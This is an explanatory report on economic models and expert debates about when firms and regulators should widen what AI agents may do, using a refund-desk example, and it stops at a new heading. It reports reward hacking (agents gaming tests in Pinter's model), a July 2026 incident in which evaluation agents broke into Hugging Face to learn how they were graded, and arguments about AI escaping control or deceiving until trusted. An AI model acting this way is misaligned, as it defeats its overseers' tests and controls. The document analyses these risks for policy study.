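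People learn by waiting. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. A planner who cares about everyone's losses should switch a sector to the new technology when

*αQ*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη* × [*Q*ₒ/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − *α*)*Q*ₙ/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)].

The left side is the extra output from switching now, where *Q*ₒ and *Q*ₙ are the quality of the old and new technologies and *α* is how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, *μ* is the current probability that the new technology is disastrous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if it is, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket is the total future loss of a trapped sector, which loses the old technology's output and suffers damage, *δ*, that exceeds what the new technology produces. *ρ* is the discount rate, and the two *g*'s are the technologies' growth rates.

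Adoption should be gradual because sectors differ in how much damage they would suffer. The planner starts with the least dangerous sectors and adds others as *μ* falls. In the paper's numerical example, the initial probability of a disastrous technology is 20%, half of the sectors that adopt it would be trapped, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, then under the formula only 3% of sectors use the new technology after 20 years, but 78% do after 40.

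Slower adoption can be optimal for a technology that improves faster. If the technology grows by 3.8% a year, the formula gives adoption in 5% of sectors after 20 years, slightly more than before, but only 30% after 40 years. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows along with the technology's power, so the damage increases every year in a sector that can't stop using it. At a discount rate of 4%, a dollar of yearly damage has a present value of about $71 if it grows by 2.6% a year and $500 if it grows by 3.8%. The benefits of fast growth also come mostly in the distant future, so a short delay reduces them relatively little.

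This result is sensitive to the chosen numbers. The jump from $71 to $500 happens because 3.8% is so close to the discount rate of 4%. The result also holds only if the damage after a disaster exceeds the technology's benefits. In a sector where the benefits would still exceed the damage, faster growth can favour faster adoption.

Firms in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage, just as the refund company pays only a fifth of each loss. In one version, a firm whose sector would suffer damage of 4 acts as if the damage were 2. With the slower-growing technology, the formula implies that firms complete adoption after about 31 years, while the planner would take about 43. This happens even though each sector has only one firm and therefore no price competition. Competition like that between the refund companies would presumably add to the pressure to adopt early,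 but the model can't be used to estimate how much.

A uniform tax on using the technology would slow adoption in every sector, but it wouldn't change which sectors adopt first, because firms with the least to lose would still go first. Acemoglu and Lensman mention AI-made disinformation, which could be terrible for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A uniform tax high enough to stop those companies could also stop harmless uses elsewhere. The tax can produce the best outcome only if the sectors where the technology is most dangerous to society are also the ones where it is most dangerous to the firms using it.

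The alternative is to let low-damage sectors use the technology freely and ban it from high-damage sectors until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox. They prove that if sectors differ only in their damages and firms never bear the full damage, some version of this policy is better than no regulation. A tax and a sandbox together generally work better than either alone. The model therefore supports temporarily confining a risky technology to low-stakes work.

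How long the restraint should last depends on how fast people learn. With taxes tailored to each sector, the right tax eventually falls to zero only if *λ*, the rate of learning, exceeds the technology's growth rate. Otherwise, the possible damage grows faster than confidence in the technology, so the tax never reaches zero. This condition is hard to meet for AI, because each new model may fail in ways that experience with the last one didn't reveal.

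### Learning about harm through use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about a technology at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. This simplifies the mathematics, but a firm that keeps an AI agent from handling refunds for ten years may know little more after that time about how the agent handles them.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes that people discover a technology's harms by using it. The model has two periods. If the technology is harmful, the probability of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, rising from zero with no adoption to one with full adoption.

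Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 3. The second period counts for nine-tenths as much as the first. Without any learning, a planner should adopt only if the probability of harm is below a third. Now suppose that the probability is 45%, people learn through use, and they can stop using the technology if it proves harmful. Adopting it everywhere loses 0.35 on average in the first period but gains 0.495 in the second, when the planner keeps the technology only if it is safe. Full adoption remains worthwhile until the probability of harm reaches about 49%. (The manuscript prints this limit with a sign error, which would raise it to about 90%. The payoff equation directly above it gives 49%.)

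In the four cases Gans compares, the direction of the effect depends on how people learn and whether they can undo adoption. The table describes a planner as optimistic if the expected benefit initially exceeds the expected damage.

| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Learning favours faster adoption | Slower for an optimistic planner; sometimes faster for a pessimistic one |
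| In a laboratory, over time | Learning makes no difference | Slower for an optimistic planner; no difference for a pessimistic one |

The refund desk could learn in both ways. A trial in which the agent only proposes decisions would show its ordinary error rate. But customers have no reason to try to deceive an agent that can't pay them. Gans also argues that laboratory tests of AI in general can miss harms that depend on how people react to the system. So some evidence about the agent will be available only after it has the authority to pay.

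That argument supports a trial rather than full adoption. Gans's result strongly favours speed partly because, in the model, the chance of discovering harm rises in proportion to adoption, right up to 100% adoption. In practice, a random sample of a few thousand cases gives a good measure of an agent's average error rate, however many cases it handles. If a small trial provides most of the information, the firm has little reason to expose everyone else to possible harm.

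Reversibility is also a matter of degree. The firm can switch the agent off in a minute, but if it has dismissed its clerks, it may need months to replace them. Keeping some clerks employed and doing the work regularly makes the trial easier to reverse, which strengthens the case for running it.

### Limited release as a test

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a single developer that can run a beta test, releasing a system to a limited number of users before deciding whether to release it to everyone. The developer chooses the number of test users, *m*. The probability that the test reveals anything is (*m*/*κ*)^*α*, where *κ* is the number of users needed to be certain that it will. The exponent *α* is below 1, and the lower it is, the more likely a small test is to reveal something. If *α* is 0.5, testing on 1% of the users needed for certainty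 has a 10% chance of producing useful information. If *α* is 0.1, the chance is 63%.

The developer and society disagree about when to test because the developer bears only part of the harm to others. Suppose each licence is worth $100 to its buyer and does $300 of harm to other people, of which the developer expects to bear a tenth. The developer can charge $100 per licence and expects to lose only $30, so it releases the system to everyone at once, and society loses $200 per licence. Even when the developer does test first, it tests on at least as many people as society would want, and it is less willing to withdraw the system afterwards.

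Buyers who expect a system to harm them pay less for it, which gives the developer a reason to be careful. If buyers overlook the harm, the price doesn't reflect it, and the developer releases more than it otherwise would. Price therefore protects informed buyers from harm to themselves, as in the refund market, but it doesn't protect other people.

Guerreiro and colleagues say that when they first presented their paper, people often found it implausible that a firm would limit a release to learn about risks to society. They now point to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example.

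The example shows that developers sometimes limit releases voluntarily, but it is weaker evidence of why. In the model, a developer that bears none of the harm to others never limits a release to protect them. A developer tests before release only if it expects to bear enough of the harm itself, or if buyers are worried about their own safety. A developer might also limit a release for publicity or because it is short of computing power. If expected losses explain the restraint, it will weaken when the developer finds a way to shift those losses to someone else.

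Making developers pay for all the harm they cause would solve the problem if they agreed with society about the risks, but Guerreiro and colleagues show that it fails when developers are more optimistic. In the licence example, a developer that expects $80 of harm instead of $300 will release the system even if it has to pay for all the harm. Liability also fails when the damage exceeds what the developer can pay. A regulator could in theory charge a tax in advance and adjust it for each developer's optimism. But optimistic developers would owe more, so they would all claim to be pessimistic.

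The paper therefore recommends a rule that doesn't depend on what developers believe. If the risks are uncertain enough, the regulator limits the first release to a chosen number of users. It then looks at the results and either approves a wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. This comes close to requiring good results before every expansion. In the model, the two-step rule produces the best possible outcome for society.

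In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) also let the developer choose how novel the system would be, and reached a weaker result. A regulator could threaten to reject anything riskier than the ideal design. But once the developer has paid to build a riskier system, society may be better off approving it than wasting it. The developer knows this and builds a system that is too risky. The 2026 version's result is stronger partly because it leaves out the choice of design.

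The same problem could weaken any promise to withdraw an AI system after a bad test. By then, customers may depend on it and the developer may have built a business around it. The two-step rule also depends on withdrawal ending the harm. If a release is irreversible, as when anyone can download the model, a beta test on the public comes too late, so the regulator has to decide before the first release.

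More competition can also make the regulator's job harder. Guerreiro and colleagues describe a 2024 model by Callander and Li in which established firms know more than the regulator about a new technology. Because these firms profit from the existing technology, they support a change only if it is a real improvement. New entrants have no such profits to lose, so they push for approval whenever it would make them money. As competition increases, the regulator gets less reliable information and approves fewer beneficial innovations. Competition can therefore lead a regulator to keep useful systems out, as well as push firms to expand too early.

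### Can market prices discipline AI?

Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, makes a more optimistic argument about markets. In Pinter's model, firms own AI agents, and each agent divides its computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task. For example, a software agent might work on passing its performance tests without solving the problem its owner cares about. The agent values both its firm's profit and its score on the unauthorised task. The owner can't directly control how the agent divides its capacity.

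Suppose agents across the economy start to neglect their useful work. Firms then have less use for the human workers who complement the AI, so wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable. Because the agents care about profit, they shift some capacity back to useful work. Pinter calls this effect price discipline.

A shared danger can weaken the effect. As the agents divert more capacity, a common loss becomes more likely, such as a failure that spreads through systems many firms use. The loss reduces profits but leaves the agents' test scores unchanged. As the danger grows, useful work becomes less rewarding to the agents, so they divert even more capacity.

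The same economy can therefore settle at very different levels of diversion. In one example, agents with the same technology and preferences divert either about 3% or about 87% of their capacity. The chance of a common loss is about 14% in the first case and 99% in the second. A third outcome, at 35%, is unstable. Useful work is worthwhile when everyone expects little diversion, so agents mostly do it, but it hardly seems worth doing when everyone expects a lot. Raising the weight that agents place on their test scores by about a fifth would eliminate the low-diversion outcome. The example is deliberately extreme, since the common loss destroys 99% of output.

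Even in the good outcome, firms may install too much AI because each ignores how its own investment affects wages and the common risk. In one single-sector illustration, firms install about 16% more capacity than is best for society.

With two sectors, the result can reverse in one of them. In Pinter's example, agents in the first sector divert 61% of their capacity and agents in the second divert almost none. Expanding the second sector makes the first sector's product relatively scarce and raises its price, which leads the first sector's agents to return capacity to useful work. A small charge on AI capacity therefore makes people better off in the first sector's case but worse off in the second's. This gives a new reason why one rule for all sectors falls short. A uniform charge still makes people better off in this example, though less than charging the first sector alone, and it also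 helps in all 27 variations that Pinter tried.

When every firm spends more on verifying its AI agents, the agents do more useful work, firms compete for workers, and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which offsets part of the gain, so firms don't necessarily spend too little on verification. But if they move a little money from new AI capacity to verification, the shared risk falls and people are better off. This suggests that a firm should pay for extra verification partly by running less AI, which is the opposite of what competition encourages.

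Price discipline is a weak substitute for restrictions on unreliable AI because it works only on agents that care about profit and choose to neglect their work. Pinter doesn't count an honest failure as diversion, so wage changes won't correct a refund agent that tries its best and still sends the wrong amount. Price discipline also doesn't help a firm with one bad agent, because a single agent is too small to affect wages.

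To judge how serious the problem might be, Pinter asked four language models, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, to suggest values for the model's main parameters. Each gave three assessments of an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms, estimating how strongly agents value their test scores, how likely a common loss would be if agents diverted 10% of their capacity, and how much income would remain after such a loss. Their central estimates imply a single outcome with fairly little diversion and little extra danger from the common risk. Their worst scenarios imply much larger losses.

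These answers are weak evidence. The language models were estimating how often systems like themselves would misbehave in hypothetical firms, so they had no company records to draw on. They also learned from much of the same text, which makes their twelve assessments far weaker evidence than twelve independent measurements. Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory and says that measuring agents' preferences would take careful statistical work. The conclusion that AI diversion is low "for now" is therefore a guess, but the warning that the same economy could have either a good or a bad outcome follows from the economic model.

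### From the models to actual restrictions

None of these economists estimated a model from records of firms or governments expanding what AI is allowed to do. Acemoglu and Lensman took their growth rates from a consulting firm's forecast. For the risk of disaster, they took the roughly 10% chance of existential catastrophe that AI experts gave in a survey and doubled it to include lesser disasters. Gans's argument is purely theoretical. Guerreiro and colleagues cite real cases of limited release, including Project Glasswing and regulators' test programmes for financial products and self-driving cars, but use no data from them. The models can show that a restriction would fail under certain conditions, but not how often those conditions occur or how many months a restriction lasts once a competitor abandons it.

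These models also leave out some of the ways in which scope expands. In most of them, adoption means the share of sectors or people that use a technology, so a firm that multiplies its clerk's caseload hasn't adopted anything new. The models that include learning have no competing firms, and the refund companies and racing teams compete without learning about the risks. A real firm is usually still collecting evidence about its agent when a rival cuts its prices. To estimate how firms respond, researchers would need to know when each one widened its agent's scope, what evidence it had at the time, and what its rivals had just done.

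## Arguments about whether restrictions hold as AI grows more capable

Computer scientists and AI risk researchers disagree about whether slow adoption by organisations will keep unreliable AI out of consequential tasks as the technology improves. A company that could save $7.50 a case by letting an AI agent decide refunds unchecked has a motive to do so, but many companies pass up such savings for years because their lawyers object or their software is old. Much of the dispute is about how organisations behave, so it would continue even if everyone agreed on how fast AI will improve.

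### Slow adoption where errors are costly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two members of the Princeton group that measured agents' reliability, make the fullest case for expecting restrictions to hold. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They call AI "normal" in the sense that it is like electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform the economy.

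Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a new AI method has effects only after somebody turns it into a product, people start using it, and organisations rearrange their work around it. Each step is slow where errors do serious harm, because developers can't foresee every condition in which a complex model will be used, regulators want evidence, and nobody can let a system learn by failing on real patients. These obstacles lie outside the model, so a better model doesn't remove them. They conclude that AI will keep entering high-stakes work slowly, even if its capability rises fast. They also predict that organisations will give a system consequential decisions only after it has performed reliably in less critical work, which they call "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology".

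Their main evidence is a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these systems use decades-old statistical methods, usually a regression on a few hand-picked variables. None use transformers, the kind of model behind today's chatbots.

The list shows that institutions are slow to adopt complicated models, but it is much weaker evidence that they keep unreliable ones out. An institution may choose regression because it is cheap and familiar, without considering safety. An old formula that predicts badly can harm a family under investigation as much as a new neural network can. Narayanan and Kapoor, who compiled the list in *Against Predictive Optimization*, say that these uses have proliferated.

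Their other example is a tool from Epic, an American supplier of hospital software, that was meant to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on the treatment for sepsis to predict sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why complex models are hard to test, but it also shows that a flawed test was enough to get the tool into hospitals. In the hospitals' defence, the tool only raised alerts, and doctors still made the decisions.

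Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that most tasks are mundane even in high-stakes professions, so surveys that find heavy use of AI there don't contradict the claim of slow adoption. A majority of American doctors told the American Medical Association that they use AI, but that includes transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Those figures are now old, but the distinction between mundane and consequential uses is sound. Narayanan and Kapoor credit malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices with keeping doctors from delegating their decisions.

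Software development has moved much faster. In a July 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that AI now writes most code but that people still decide what to build, verify the result and are responsible for it. His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, objects that new companies might organise themselves around AI and need much less human judgment. Even without such companies, the rule that a person is responsible for the code could remain while the amount of code grows beyond what that person can read. The same happens to the approval rule at the refund desk when the clerk's caseload rises to two thousand.

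Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect every restriction to last. If a human must approve each action, they think the human will usually end up approving actions without scrutiny or the firm will lose to a less careful rival. They put more trust in audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs, narrow access rights and actions that people can reverse. They are optimistic that organisations will keep control in some form, so their view could still be right if human approval failed at a particular firm.

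### Races between companies and between countries

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a race between competing companies can weaken safety. They call such races extremely common in industrial history and cite steamboats, mines, meatpacking and garment factories. Companies in these industries could pass the costs of poor safety on to others, and customers couldn't easily judge how safe a product was. The races stopped once regulation made the companies bear those costs. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that AI races will arise in particular sectors and that regulators of those sectors can end them. They think robotaxi firms with better safety practices have also done better commercially.

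Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a counterexample to their own argument. When a car crashes, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. The harms of a recommendation algorithm are so hard to trace that researchers still dispute them, and regulators acted slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. Liability would restrain a company that carelessly used an AI agent for refunds only if somebody could connect the loss to the agent.

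They see little reason for countries to race to deploy AI carelessly, because accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them. They compare AI with nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not reactors, and fear of accidents held reactors back. The essay excludes military AI as needing separate study. That is a large exclusion, since a military has a rival to fear and often no regulator to satisfy.

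The historical cases also show only that societies can build restrictions after harm, not that restrictions hold before it. Rules for steamboats and mines came after many people had died. Trading venues got new automatic halts after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that regulators could be too late if adoption is very rapid. As of April 2025, they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even where no regulation prevented it.

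### The first reckless users

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Narayanan debate whether slow adoption protects anyone. Ajeya Cotra was then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. She points out that the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals and law firms, determine when AI will have taken over every job, but when it first does serious harm depends on the least cautious. Criminals don't wait for a regulator's approval, and an AI company can use its newest system for its own research before any customer sees it.

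The average company's behavior can be a misleading guide to whether restrictions will hold. Suppose each of 1,000 companies independently has a 0.5% chance this year of giving an untested agent dangerous authority. On average, 995 of them will hold back, but the chance that at least one will grant that authority is over 99%.

How much this matters depends on how much harm one user can do. A company that handles refunds recklessly loses its own money and some of its customers' money, but the other 999 companies carry on. A user who starts an epidemic or releases a computer worm harms people who never adopted the AI. Cotra's argument is therefore strong for dangers that spread but weak for ordinary errors, whose effects stay mostly local.

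Narayanan replies that small harms will usually come before large ones and give people time to build defences. If no warning comes, he thinks it will most likely be because nobody measured the right things. Cotra doubts there will be time. She fears that companies will use AI mainly to speed up AI research while offering modest products, and then release systems far more capable than the public has prepared for.

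Cotra and Narayanan also disagree about how quickly reliability will improve. Cotra suspects that agents are unreliable mainly because they are poor at noticing their own mistakes and at learning from a few examples. If AI reached human level at those two skills, reliability could improve suddenly across many tasks. Narayanan thinks slow improvement is more likely but agrees that a sudden jump is logically possible. Such a jump would make restrictions very hard to maintain, because deployers would want to drop them at once, long before they had seen enough cases to rule out rare, severe failures.

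Narayanan describes several kinds of evidence that would change his mind. He would call it "really strong evidence" if outsiders could see inside AI companies and found AI leading teams, handling purchases and moving large sums. An agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding would also convince him, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell, because he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. His view would also shift a lot if a general assistant appeared in 2025 or 2026 that could book flights and send emails well enough for him to use. The same is true if a developer produced a practical skill almost entirely in the laboratory, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client.

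Most of these tests measure whether AI has become reliable. Only the one about AI companies measures whether people hand over authority, and even that test could come out positive because the AI had become reliable enough to justify it. The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI's agents do a good deal of its research work but succeed on fewer than half of the tasks that take two to four hours. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's index of their essays, lists two case studies from August 2026 under the conclusion that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. None of this evidence shows how much an AI company lets its agents decide.

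### Revisions in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have since conceded part of Cotra's case. In May 2026, in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they wrote that attackers can do harm without going through an organisation's slow process of adopting AI. Their argument from slow adoption is about jobs and the economy, while their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

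In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor are pessimistic about restricting access to models. The techniques for building AI are widely known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. A ban on releasing dangerous models would therefore delay access by a few months at most, unless governments kept tightening it. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather put the effort into resilience, for example by finding and fixing flaws in hospital computers or screening orders for synthetic DNA. So they expect restrictions on the use of AI in medicine to last, but they expect restrictions on who can obtain a model to keep weakening.

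Kapoor and Narayanan made a bigger revision to their view after an incident in July 2026. Hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to find out how the evaluation graded them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions", and had underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking.

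They maintain that known methods would have prevented the break-in. If so, the incident weakens the original argument more than a failure of unknown cause would, because one of the world's leading AI companies hadn't applied existing precautions. No regulator or customer was overseeing how OpenAI ran its own test agents, so the forces that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on in hospitals were largely missing. Cotra had warned about this problem in AI companies' internal use.

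They also claim a success, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, and the public reacted fiercely. This was the early warning Narayanan had predicted. That reading of the incident is fair, but one timely warning is little evidence that the next will also come in time, and companies still have to act on any warning they get.

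The central disagreement, over how quickly AI's effects will spread, remains. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect the pace to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what AI can do. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes very rapid progress, rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly (*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*). In a footnote to their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve its own design repeatedly.

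### Why checks may lapse once AI usually works

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to help keep people in control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made a similar observation in 2023 but drew a gloomier conclusion.

Karnofsky considered precautions such as separating the system that makes a plan from whatever carries it out, or measuring the results independently. These take more work than giving an AI a goal and a web browser and leaving it alone. While AI is unreliable, the extra work is worthwhile because the results would be useless without it. As AI improves, the precautions prevent fewer visible mistakes but still take time and money. A firm that drops one works faster, and nothing seems to go wrong. Karnofsky therefore expects a constant temptation to skimp on them, especially where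 competition is intense and few people are worried about the risks.

The refund desk stopped the reviews when its agent improved. Dropping a check can be sensible if the remaining errors are small and the firm pays for them. Karnofsky is concerned about failures that the firm doesn't see.

One objection is that people notice most failures. Car crashes and website outages are obvious, and a bank that loses money calls the police. Deployers who might be sued also have a reason to keep records of what their AI does. Karnofsky answers with examples of human employees, such as programmers who cut corners and leave faults that are discovered long after they have left. Both views are right about some errors, since customers will complain about a refund that is too small but probably not about one that is too large.

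Reviews also give the firm its error count, which makes Karnofsky's argument stronger than it first appears. At 200 cases a day and a 1.2% error rate, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors finds about two a day. If the desk stops the reviews, five times as many errors reach customers, but the agent's record seems to improve because the reviewer's reports have stopped.

A firm can have at least some evidence for its decision to cut most reviews if it still reviews a random one case in fifty, which costs 12 cents per case. Cutting every review is what Karnofsky feared firms would do. He predicted this from incentives, though, and gave no count of how many firms behave either way.

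### Organisational drift

An organisation can also abandon a precaution without deciding to. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained how in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured work as moving within three boundaries, beyond which lie bankruptcy, more work than the staff can bear, and an accident. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff save effort to avoid overload. Both pressures push work towards the accident boundary through small shortcuts that people keep taking because they succeed.

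Layers of protection can hide this movement. If a payment needs both a clerk's approval and an automatic check, a clerk who stops reading causes no visible harm as long as the check works. The engineer responsible for the check may then loosen it, trusting the clerk. Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would last, because the same pressures would use them up. He recommended making the boundary visible and teaching people to recognise when they are near it.

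The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a related process at NASA. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals in a booster rocket joint failed in cold weather. The joint's design did not allow for any hot-gas damage to the seals, yet engineers had found such damage after several earlier flights. Each time, they analysed it and judged the risk acceptable. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People at NASA came to expect damage that should have alarmed them, while mostly following the agency's own rules. The space race with the Soviet Union was largely over by then, so budget and schedule pressure can be enough to cause this even without a rival.

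At a refund desk, this might begin with an agent that occasionally pays a customer twice. The first few customers return the extra money, so the team records duplicate payments as a known issue that costs little. The team was lucky in which customers were overpaid, but six months later it takes the lack of serious problems as evidence that the agent is safe and raises its payment limit.

Much of this applies to AI. Deployers face the same pressure to save money and effort, the accident boundary is just as hard to see, and a run of good outcomes is just as tempting to mistake for proof of safety. But standards may change much faster. NASA's shifted over years of flights and formal reviews, while a firm can widen an agent's authority in an afternoon by changing a setting that applies to every copy of the agent.

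Rasmussen's boundary also stays in roughly the same place while work moves towards it, whereas with AI the boundary moves too. A better model can make a larger payment limit safe, so a team that raises the limit may be no closer to the boundary than before. A replacement model with a new flaw can suddenly bring the boundary closer, even though nobody at the firm has taken a shortcut. AI agents can also look for ways around engineers' precautions, as OpenAI's agents did, which the seals in a rocket cannot do.

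AI is easier to monitor than a rocket or a chemical plant. A firm can log every action an agent takes, rerun old cases on a new model, and plant errors to test whether the clerk reviewing the agent's work is still reading it. If someone checks the logs, this makes it easier to follow Rasmussen's advice to show people the boundary of safe operation.

Neither study can show how often drift ends in disaster. Researchers find drift by starting from an accident and working backwards, so they rarely examine organisations that relaxed a rule and turned out to be right. Rasmussen and Vaughan explain how a restriction can disappear in practice while its wording stays the same, but their work doesn't show that most restrictions disappear this way.

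### Harmless tasks and dangerous abilities

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that limiting an AI's tasks would fail even if everybody respected the limits. They argue this in *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Years earlier, senior people in AI had suggested to them that a very persuasive AI could convince the world's politicians to ban dangerous AI development. The proposal seemed safe because the AI would only need to talk.

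Yudkowsky and Soares disagree. They argue that an AI would have to predict many possible reactions and plan around them to change the mind of a politician who knows it is trying to manipulate people. Those abilities would work on other problems too, just as an AI that has learned to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. Developers train AI systems rather than designing them part by part, so they can't make these abilities work only on politicians. An AI this capable might also notice that it could pursue its goals better outside its operators' control. It would be dangerous even though its task was only to talk.

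They see the opposite problem with an AI that only produces mathematical proofs for a program to check. People would hardly need to interact with its output, but nobody has named a theorem whose proof would stop another developer from building something dangerous. They suspect that tasks narrow enough to be safe are usually too narrow to change much. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion without transforming the economy, whereas people expected ChatGPT to transform it because it was general.

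This danger is separate from ordinary unreliability, because the AI that Yudkowsky and Soares fear could do its assigned task perfectly. A refund agent's record of thirty thousand correct refunds is little evidence of what it would do if it found a way out of the firm's systems. As AI improves, errors may become rarer while this other danger grows. A firm that relaxes its restrictions as the error rate falls could therefore be giving more freedom to a system whose other abilities have become more dangerous.

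The best reply is that a restriction can limit access as well as tasks. An agent that knows how to hack a bank can't do so without a connection to one. Narayanan says people should assume that every model can escape and copy itself, and that safety shouldn't depend on this being difficult. The controls he and Kapoor prefer, such as narrow access rights and monitoring by simpler and more reliable systems, are meant to work even on a model with dangerous abilities. Most commercial tasks also don't require anything close to superhuman persuasion, so the argument applies to far fewer uses than its general form suggests.

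Access limits don't prevent harm that an AI can cause through the output it is permitted to produce. An AI that could persuade anyone to do anything, for example, could cause harm through conversation alone. Testing systems on minor tasks first can also miss dangerous behavior if a system can behave well until it gains more authority. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem that developers can detect and correct.

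The Hugging Face break-in partly supports each side. The agents applied their abilities to a target that nobody had assigned, as the example of the red and blue cars predicts. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, known controls would have stopped the agents, which supports limits on access. Neither point shows that broad ability leads to an AI that works against its operators on a catastrophic scale, which is the most contested step in the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares treat that step as close to inevitable for a sufficiently capable system, while Kapoor and Narayanan call it speculative and think further research could settle it.

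### Observations that would favour each position

Company records could help decide between several of these views. The most useful records would cover tasks where errors are serious and no special regulation applies, because a legal ban couldn't explain restraint there. The records would need to include firms where nothing went wrong.

| Position | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Organisations adopt AI slowly in high-stakes work and demand proof first | Firms hold agents back until trials on the new task succeed, even when rivals move sooner and no law requires a trial |
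| The least cautious users matter most | Serious harm comes from an attacker, a careless firm or an AI company's internal use while most hospitals and banks still restrict AI |
| Checks lapse once AI usually works | Firms cut reviews soon after visible errors become rare, without keeping a random sample or measuring severe failures |
| Organisations drift towards accidents | Written limits stay the same while reviewers spend less time per case and teams reclassify near-misses as normal |
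| Limiting tasks doesn't limit danger | AI systems trained and used only for harmless work turn out to have dangerous abilities, and use them despite well-run limits on access |

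## Experiments on reliance, supervision and bans

When a person must check an unreliable AI system's consequential work, safety depends on the share of errors that person catches. The refund example assumed this catch rate was 80% or 30%. Several experiments have measured something close to it, usually by giving professionals AI advice that the researchers knew was wrong and counting how many accepted it.

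### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 freelance recruiters to decide which job applicants were good enough at maths to interview. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave each recruiter either no AI or one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. After 12 practice applications with feedback, each recruiter judged 32 more without feedback. They earned their usual hourly rate, $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

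Recruiters without AI got 72% of decisions right and spent about 20 seconds on each application. The 75%-accurate AI raised recruiters' accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and its users spent 10 seconds longer per application. The 85%-accurate AI raised accuracy by only about 2 points, a gain that may be due to chance, and its users spent no more time than recruiters without AI. Dell'Acqua concludes that an AI can be too good for its users, because they stop making an effort.

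This is weaker evidence of laziness than it sounds, because recruiters with the better AI worked about as long as recruiters with none, and the worse AI made people work harder. It also isn't clear that the extra work led to better decisions. The difference between the two AI groups could easily be chance when decisions are simply counted as right or wrong. It is of borderline statistical significance on a ten-point scale that also accounts for the recruiters' confidence.

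The AI's accuracy on its own matters at least as much. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the better AI would have got about 85% right. The recruiters who used it rejected roughly a quarter of its recommendations, which on balance lowered their accuracy to about 74%. These figures would give a firm more reason to dismiss the recruiters than to make them more attentive.

### Doctors given wrong advice

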